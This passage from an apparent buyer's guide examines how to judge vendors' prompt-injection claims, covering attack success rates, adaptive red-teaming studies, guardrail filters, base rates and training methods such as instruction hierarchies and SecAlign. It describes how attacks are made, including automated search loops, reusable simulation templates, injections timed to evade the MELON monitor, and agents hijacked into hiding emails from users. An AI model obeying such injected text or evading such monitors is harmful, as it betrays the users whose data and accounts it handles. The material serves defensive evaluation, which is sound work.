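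The advertising for Dots is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier advice. In December 2025 OpenAI told Atlas users to avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action was needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Nine months later it advertised agents that bring users finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model* quotes the claim that they can "handle everything".

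OpenAI added protections to Dots. The agents need the user's consent to change a password or permanently delete data, and their tools are read-only when they look for useful work in the background. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Together with better models, these measures may justify giving an agent more freedom than Atlas had, but a customer would need test results to know.

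### What a partial fix is worth

Partial fixes can prevent a lot of harm, and Grigg's essay contains a formula for how much. If a successful attack would cost C and has probability p, the expected loss is C × p. A defence that reduces the probability by a fraction s and the cost by a fraction S leaves an expected loss of C × p × (1 − s) × (1 − S).

Suppose a data theft would cost a company $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $50,000. A vendor retrains its model so that attacks succeed 80% less often, and limits the product's access so that a successful attack does half the damage. The expected loss falls to $5,000. Neither measure solves prompt injection, but together they remove 90% of the expected loss.

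An exaggerated claim can cancel that benefit. If the company believes the problem is solved and connects the assistant to data worth ten times as much, the expected loss returns to $50,000. Real figures are also far less certain. Grigg's main point was that nobody can measure s reliably, because attackers change their methods once they meet a defence.

Vendors also find it hard to describe layers of defence briefly. OpenAI trains its model to ignore hostile instructions, runs filters and monitors around it, and watches for new attacks across all its users. Willison liked that last measure because OpenAI can respond for everyone as soon as it spots an attack, though this doesn't help the first victims. No slogan could explain all of this, and a page of qualifications would probably inform fewer people. But Willison worried that talk of several layers can create a false sense of security too.

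### Telling an overclaim from an honest simplification

A simplification is honest if the missing details would not change what the customer does. It becomes an overclaim if believing it would lead a customer to do something the vendor's own security staff advise against. "We train our agent to resist prompt injection" passes this test because it describes an effort without ruling out failure. The Atlas launch page mostly passes because it included both the warning and the advice, but its invitation to import every password was hard to reconcile with them. "Built to handle everything" does worse because, although few people would take it literally, it encourages customers to connect more accounts and give broader instructions than OpenAI's earlier advice would allow.

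What the vendor knew when it announced the fix also matters. A vendor that learned of a bypass only later made a mistake, which it can correct by changing the announcement. If it already had an unresolved report of that bypass, it misled its customers. Buyers can ask when the vendor received each report and compare those dates with the date of the announcement.

Buyers can also ask the vendor to write the advertised claim into the contract. The vendor's lawyers may refuse out of caution even if the claim is true. But if the sales team says an outsider's email can't make the assistant send data out, and the lawyers won't put that in the contract, buyers should plan for the possibility that it can.

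## Reading a vendor's numbers: what an attack success rate shows

A vendor that won't put its security claim in a contract may still offer a percentage, usually an attack success rate. This is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The two measures can give very different results for the same product, and neither means much unless the vendor discloses how many tries the attacker had.

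### How repeated tries change the rate

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once within k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two vendors might both advertise an attack success rate of 1%. Vendor A means 1% per try. Vendor B gave its attacker 100 tries at each scenario and counted a success if any of them worked, so its rate per try is about 0.01%.

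| Tries | Vendor A: 1% per try | Vendor B: 1% within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 9.6% |

Anthropic once reported a 1% attack success rate for an attacker that combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The size of that risk depends on which column of the table the 1% belongs in.

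The formula is only a rough guide, because real tries are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one try, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. Independent tries would have given about 38% in ten and 99% in 100. The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each try has a 2% chance of success in half of a vendor's scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 1% per try, but the attacker succeeds in only 43% of scenarios within 100 tries and can never exceed 50%.

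Attackers who learn from their failures push the rate up. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios, reading each reply before writing the next attempt. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% within 15. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, would succeed at least once only 14% of the time. The defending model had no memory of earlier attempts, so the increase could not have come from drawing it into a long conversation.

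An average can also hide one very weak spot. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. A buyer whose product resembles that scenario would learn little from the averages.

### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed collection of attacks, often ones written against older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they can show whether an update has brought back an old flaw. But a vendor can tune its defence until it passes the test, and a real attacker will try something that isn't in the collection.

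In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (April 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences with adaptive attacks and bypassed every one, with success rates consistently above 50%.

A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

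| How the defence works | Defence | Result of the strongest automated attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
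| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a hidden check to detect a hijack | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

For comparison, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the other defences in the first, second and last groups target prompt injection.

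The automated attacks all work in a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used three versions:

- A gradient-based attack calculates from the model's internal workings which changes to the text should help. The researchers found this the least reliable kind.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they come closer to working.
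- A search-based attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model rewrite the best ones.

They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, static attacks succeeded in none, the search attack in 69%, and the human participants collectively in 100%. The last figure means that at least one participant succeeded in each scenario, so a single attacker would probably do worse.

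Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, however much computation that took. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors running for a day doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. They also gave some attacks more access than an outsider would normally have. When attacking a filter, for example, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

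Tests of the MELON defence give an idea of how much such access matters. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model tries to use the same tools again, the stranger's text must have caused it. Even without knowledge of this design, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew the design reached 95% by making the injection stay inactive during the second run.

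Nasr and colleagues tested each defence the way its developers had, so their percentages can't be used to rank the twelve defences. The percentages also don't apply directly to a complete product built on a newer model. They do show that a near-zero attack success rate in a static test is very weak evidence of security. This applies to commercial defences as well as academic ones, since Model Armor comes from Google and Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS. The team, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a buyer can reasonably hold those three vendors to the paper's standard.

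### A public competition against thirteen models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, held a public competition on indirect prompt injection with the UK's AI Security Institute and several model makers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. Each entrant controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary.

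The entrants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Other Claude models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on a difficult science test, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded that resistance depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

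The results also depend heavily on the method of counting. Entrants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least one entrant succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. Both figures are accurate, and a vendor would naturally prefer the first. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But entrants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of the roughly 67,600 submissions succeeded.

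The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor can therefore get a low attack success rate by testing with attacks developed against weaker models.

One entrant's template, built around a pretend simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Against the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again at least half the time. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 tries on average for a first success, but perhaps only two to succeed against the next victim who uses the same product. This reuse is probably the most important way in which real tries differ from the independent tries the formula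 assumes.

The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because entrants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of real breaches. The competition did not test attacks that develop over several turns, and most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the entrants showed little sign of running out of ideas.

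Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, meaning the model together with the software that runs it. Results from the bounty would be more useful to a buyer, because buyers don't buy the model alone.

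### The latest rates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Model makers publish many of their attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark that Gray Swan compiled from successful competition attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of browser agents. The OpenAI figures below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For Google, SecurityWeek reports the result of an automated adaptive attack.

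| Model | Attack | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | One try | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks | Within 15 tries, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
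| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Adaptive attack that revises its text until it works | Email scenario | 53.6% |

These rates can't be ranked against one another, even when the benchmarks have the same name. Anthropic and OpenAI also both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 20.0%, and OpenAI reported 27.0%. They may have used different benchmark editions, settings or safeguards.

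Comparisons within one company's results are more reliable. In Anthropic's test, attacks succeeded ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5, and in OpenAI's, they succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against Sol. If Astra had improved on Sol by the same proportion in Anthropic's test, its rate there would have been about 6%, still higher than Opus 5's. But that figure is a guess based on two tests that gave different results for Sol.

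The benchmark is also static. OpenAI's version used attacks from competitions held in early 2026 and April, months before Astra's release, so the 15 tries were existing attacks that nobody had adapted to Astra. Gray Swan also gives model makers the attacks on their own models to help them improve. That is a sensible use of the data, but a model may get better at resisting this style of attack without improving as much against new ones. A skilled person working on either model for a week would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest.

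OpenAI's 0.21% has a similar weakness. The company trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and then used GPT-Red's tests to measure the result. In a separate test of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. A buyer should ask whether the prompt injection test included the same precaution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a product.

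Google's high rate doesn't mean its product is the weakest. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that Google makes its attacks as strong as possible, because weak ones reveal little. The attacker has to extract private information from conversations it hasn't seen, which is harder than getting a model to misbehave in general. The same kind of attack had succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, so 53.6% was a real improvement. Both models are now old, and Google DeepMind published a newer study in November 2026.

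The Decoder based its headline about Opus 5 on a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures in about 5% of such tests (because 0.977^129 is about 0.05). Attackers, however, look for situations where their attacks work rather than picking them at random.

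An attack success rate of zero in one setting may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time in one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. With extra safeguards on, the rate within 200 tries was 57.1%.

Finally, the rate has to be measured on the model the product uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every prompt injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared, so resistance to injection and refusal of misuse don't always improve together. Anthropic has since released two newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A product may instead run on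 a cheaper model such as Haiku 5.5, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes as a clear improvement on its predecessor. In Gray Swan's competition, the cheap Claude model failed more than twice as often as the expensive one.

### Whether the tests are too hard, and who can repeat them

An attack success rate from adaptive testing probably overstates the danger from a stranger with no inside knowledge. A stranger who emails a company's assistant usually can't see the employee's conversation or the names of the assistant's tools, but entrants in the competition could see both. A vendor might therefore object that adaptive testers have more access and patience than any real attacker, and would be partly right.

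The objection that real attackers lack the patience for this is weaker, because an attacker can often open an account with the same product and practise there. The victim then receives only the finished attack, and the vendor may never connect it with the hundreds of failures that came before. Google's adaptive attack also needed no knowledge of how the model works. Attackers will persist longer for a larger reward. The web pages Google searched in early 2026 held mostly crude attempts, but an assistant that can approve payments would be worth weeks of work. Adaptive results should therefore matter more to a buyer with such an assistant than to one whose assistant only summarises public pages.

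Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside items a day. Most of those items are harmless, but if attackers sent a company 1,000 attacks as good as the ones in Gray Swan's benchmark, and each had a 0.2% chance of working, two would succeed on average.

Outsiders also can't repeat many of the strongest tests. Gray Swan published its test environment but only 95 of its attacks, all of which targeted Qwen and failed against every closed model. It runs the full benchmark for others on request. An independent researcher can check how the scoring works but can't reproduce Anthropic's 2.0% without Gray Swan's help. There are good reasons to withhold the full set, which would help criminals and let vendors block just the published texts. Some researchers have still been more open. Jain and colleagues released 945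 transcripts and a set of attacks that others can replay, and Zhan and colleagues published their code.

One solution would be for a single tester to run the same attacks on every vendor's product, with the same settings, and publish all the results. Gray Swan could do that, but model makers sponsor its competitions, so a buyer would also want to know who paid for the test and whether a vendor could withhold a bad result.

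### What a usable number includes

A vendor could fit all the necessary details into a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "An automated attacker had 100 tries at each of 200 office tasks and revised its attack based on the assistant's replies. It had no access to the assistant's internal workings or the user's conversation. With the product's normal defences on, the attacker extracted private data in two tasks. Without an attack, the assistant completed 94% of the tasks with the defences on and 96% with them off."

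The result is again 1%, but now a buyer can tell what it means. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 tries, which makes this 1% stronger evidence for the defence. The attacker had the access a stranger could realistically get, though a colleague or former employee might know more about the user's work.

The attacks aimed to steal private data, whereas StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase. That is a good way to study the weakness, but it shows little about how easily an attacker could steal data from a particular product. A success rate for data theft also leaves out false summaries and unwanted payments, which a vendor should report separately.

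An attack success rate describes the deployed product only if the test included the defences customers get. Vendors often test the model alone, which can overstate the risk if the product places firm limits around the model, or understate it if the product gives the model more tools. Limits outside the model need their own tests.

The last figures in the example show how much the defences reduce the assistant's usefulness. An assistant that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless for handling email. Filters can also make a product less useful by blocking harmless messages, to a greater extent than their vendors admit. If a vendor reports only the attacks it stopped, a buyer can run a week of ordinary work through the product and count the tasks it fails to finish.

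## Judging filters sold as guardrails

A company worried about prompt injection can buy a guardrail, a separate product that filters what goes into or comes out of the main model. The filter's value depends mostly on what it has to recognise and what happens when it misses something.

### How a guardrail is built

Most guardrails are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one to defend against jailbreaks. The researchers first wrote rules that allowed, for example, explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then generated requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and added a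 lot of harmless text to teach the classifier what ordinary use looks like.

The finished classifier gives each text a score, and the product blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Adding a second check involves the same trade-off. Claude Code has a filter that examines the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's figures, reproduced by the weblog gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions the filter missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of such actions, so the true share missed could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

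A developer can put a filter before the main model, after it, or between the model and its tools. Anthropic's output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so the product can cut the answer off partway through. This avoids the mistake in SearchLeak, where Copilot cleaned up an answer only after the browser had started displaying it. But the software around a filter can still fail. In one of Anthropic's tests, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

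A buyer should also ask which text the filter covers. Anthropic states that the safety classifiers on its Opus 5 models check files, search results and connected accounts as well as the user's message. But those classifiers screen for subjects such as hacking and biology, so checking more text doesn't make them a defence against prompt injection.

### Why a filter has the same difficulty as the model

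A filter that is itself a language model processes text the same way as the model it protects, and also has no firm boundary between instructions and data. It often lacks the context it needs, such as who sent a message. "Please send the supplier list to the address below" is an ordinary request if it comes from a colleague, but an attempted theft if it comes from a stranger. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch well-developed attacks. It compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

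Filters are usually smaller than the main model because they have to check all the traffic cheaply. The main model may therefore understand text that the filter can't.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two dedicated prompt-injection filters. One wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Neither filter would be much use, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise the first one's low false-alarm rate or the second one's high detection rate.

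Some filters seem to react partly to vocabulary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, though other filters did much better. Granite could block a lot of mail at an IT department that discusses prompt injection by email.

An attacker can also search for what a filter misses, because each blocked attempt gives some information about what to change. Such searches defeated all four filters in the study of twelve defences.

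### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's assistant reads one million documents a day, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter catches 99 attacks and lets one through. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999 false alarms. The company gets about 10,100 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real.

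Let r be the share of documents that are malicious, d the share of those the filter catches, and f the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is rd / (rd + (1 − r)f). When attacks are rare, f affects this share far more than d does. In the next table, d stays at 99%, which is generous because reducing false alarms normally means missing more attacks.

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
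|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 21,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

These rates are realistic, at least down to 0.1%. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. Error rates are higher on harder tests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and singled out one for making few errors of either kind when judging prompts. That model still missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones.

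If each alarm takes a minute to check, 10,100 alarms would take 21 people a full working day. They would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them. If the filter blocks documents automatically instead, it will block nearly 10,000 legitimate ones a day, and employees will soon ask for it to be loosened.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these problems, since a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the documents in the example correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore recommends judging filters by how many attacks they catch at a low, fixed rate of false alarms. That catch rate still only describes the attacks in the test, and the filter might miss all 100 malicious documents if one practised attacker wrote them.

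### A test of nine defence configurations

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a longer test. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model attacked the chatbot, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and using the most successful attempts to write the next ones. The study included more than 20,000 attacks.

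The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1. They considered a defence broken at 0.9, a score that usually meant all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Broken in round 9 |
| Filter on incoming text | Broken in round 39 |
| Orders not to reveal secrets | Broken in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Broken in round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Broken in round 247 |
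| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Broken in round 277 |
| All defences except the output check | Minor leaks, but no secret, in 500 rounds |
| Output check alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leaks in 500 rounds |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke when it was the only defence in use. The input filter, which combined fixed patterns with a language model, broke before any other defence. None of these defences had broken after 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have made them look much stronger.

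The output check was ordinary software that compared each answer with the system prompt and blocked any answer that repeated part of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. The check worked because the developer knew the secrets in advance, so the software only had to look for a few known strings, and nothing an attacker wrote could make it skip that search.

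But the perfect result is partly due to how the test was scored. The scoring used the same kind of exact matching as the output check, so a disguised secret would have passed the check without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They also work mostly for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

This kind of output check would be much less effective for an assistant that reads a mailbox. Nobody can list every private fact in advance, and a paraphrase can reveal a fact without repeating any of its words. The user is also supposed to see text from the mailbox, so the same sentence can be a correct answer on the user's screen and a leak in an email to a stranger. An attacker who wants a false summary or an unauthorised payment doesn't need the answer to contain a secret. For passwords and access tokens, the researchers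 suggest the safer approach of keeping them out of the prompt altogether.

### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff argues that guardrails don't work and make their buyers overconfident. He ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks.

Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculative. A security company attacks a customer's model with automated tools, shows the alarmed customer the harmful results, and offers a guardrail as the remedy. Such tools find weaknesses in every current model, so the customer learns little about its own product. The vendor then claims that the guardrail catches 99% of attacks, based on a test that uses a fixed set of attacks. Schulhoff's main evidence that this misleads buyers is the study of twelve defences, which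 he co-wrote.

His argument about the number of possible prompts is less convincing. He calculates that this number has a million zeros, so even a filter that catches 99% of attacks misses more than anyone could test. But an attacker can't test them all either, so the filter's value depends on how much work it takes to find an attack that succeeds.

He reports that participants in his live challenges kept going until they got past the guardrails, even when it took longer. This is evidence against guardrails as a deterrent, though people who enter a hacking challenge are probably more persistent than most criminals and have no reason to fear being caught.

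Schulhoff has a business interest too. He sells courses on attacking AI systems, and his team offers private red-teaming and security advice, so he may gain when customers stop trusting automated products. His position is less absolute than his title suggests. He thinks monitoring is valuable, and that very specific guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors, may have some use. He also thinks most companies don't need a guardrail, because a chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do little damage.

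### What a filter adds as one layer

A filter can slow an attack. In the April test, the attacker needed 30 more rounds, or about 300 more attempts, with the filter on incoming text than with no defence. An automated attacker can make those extra attempts with very little effort. But when the researchers combined the filter with all the other defences except the output check, the attacker got no secret in 5,000 attempts. Weak defences can therefore form a considerable obstacle together, though 5,000 attempts don't show that they would stop a determined attacker.

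Filters also produce records that a vendor can use to catch later attacks. A reader of Schulhoff's essay pointed out that people become harder to fool after facing several attempted cons, and wondered whether AI could have something similar. A vendor can use the records to suspend an account after repeated blocked attempts, or to search for texts like the ones it blocked. An attacker who practises elsewhere will leave fewer traces in those records.

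A warning can come too late to stop an attack. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs attacked Manus, an AI agent, through an email, and that Manus alerted its owner only after the attacker's code had run. The flaw has since been fixed. When a vendor says its filter detects attacks, a buyer should ask whether the product waits for the filter's decision before it acts.

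What the filter replaces also matters. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each risky action, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stop paying attention after clicking "approve" many times. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the 3% doesn't prove carelessness. Still, a filter that misses 17% of overreaching actions could be safer than a user who approves nearly everything, though it would be a poor replacement for a sandbox that makes the dangerous action impossible.

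### Constitutional classifiers and narrow subjects

The best evidence for guardrails comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That evidence is about jailbreaks, so it doesn't apply to malicious instructions in a stranger's email.

Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but they were attacking an early version of the filter that refused many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. With it, the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than it did without it. So the version that withstood the 3,000 hours of attacks was not the one with the low refusal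 rate. Anthropic later reported that one participant in a bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger design that needs less compute. A check that takes very little compute reads the main model's internal calculations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a better classifier, which judges the question and answer together. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak. The company's own staff wrote the paper, and they concede in a footnote that outside experts used automated tools and substantial effort to break an intermediate version.

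These classifiers have an easier task than an injection filter. Their developers can write down what is forbidden, few users have a legitimate need for it, and a dangerous answer is dangerous whoever asks for it. With injection, an action that an attacker requests in one case may be what the user wants in another. Schulhoff similarly argues that it is easier to train a model never to discuss bombs than to teach it when it should send an email.

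A narrow subject also makes false alarms easier to accept. Anthropic set the classifiers for its Fable 5 model to block requests it knew were probably harmless. As a result, many legitimate biology questions went to a less capable model, which Anthropic justified on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. A mail assistant can't be this cautious, because it would be useless if it withheld a large share of ordinary mail.

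### When a filter is a real control

A filter is a real defence if it reliably does a defined job, such as keeping a known password out of answers. A filter with a less exact job can also be a real defence, provided that adaptive testing shows how much effort it adds for an attacker and the buyer can handle the false alarms. For prompt injection in ordinary documents, the buyer also needs limits on what a hijacked model can do.

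The same filter can be useful or theatre, depending on how a company uses it. One company might block its mail assistant from sending anything outside the company, and use the filter's alarms to find out who is attacking it. Another might treat the vendor's "99%" claim as reason enough to let its assistant read every mailbox and contact any website.

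## Judging a model trained to resist

A developer can also train the main model to ignore a stranger's instructions, so that less depends on a filter. A buyer gets this defence with the model, without buying anything extra, but may lose it when the vendor switches to a different model.

### How developers train a model to resist

The training has four steps:

- The developer labels each piece of text by its source, so that the user's request has more authority than an email or a web page.
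- An attacker, usually another language model, puts hostile instructions into the emails and web pages of practice tasks.
- The developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring those instructions. This means adjusting the model's internal numbers so that such responses become more likely.
- The attacker searches for texts that still work on the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

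*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to respect such labels. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, then the user's message, then tool results such as web pages. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions if they fit the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not obey an order to sell a car for $1.

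To train the model on compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting ones. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

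In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust, and the model also resisted some kinds of attack it had not been trained on. Describing the ranking of instructions in the system prompt worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

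This training can also make the labels a weakness. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to any text under a privileged label. If a product pastes a stranger's email into the user's message, the training helps the attacker. The ranks are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published method with more than three or four levels, while an office assistant may have to distinguish between a manager, a colleague, a supplier and a stranger.

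### From SecAlign to SecPO

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input containing an attack, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the attacker. The training makes the first response more likely relative to the second, while keeping the model close to its original version so that it stays useful.

A later version, Meta-SecAlign, had low attack success rates in static tests but failed against adaptive attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identified two causes: the training attacks were fixed and weak, and the training method kept the model close to an original that was itself easy to hijack.

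SecPO and Meta-SecAlign both minimise −ln σ(β ln(R/R₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a setting, here 0.1. R is the probability of the good response divided by the probability of the hijacked one in the model being trained, and R₀ is the same ratio in the original model. Meta-SecAlign calculates R₀ from the attacked text. SecPO deals with the original model's weakness by calculating R₀ from the same text without the attack, on which the original model behaves well.

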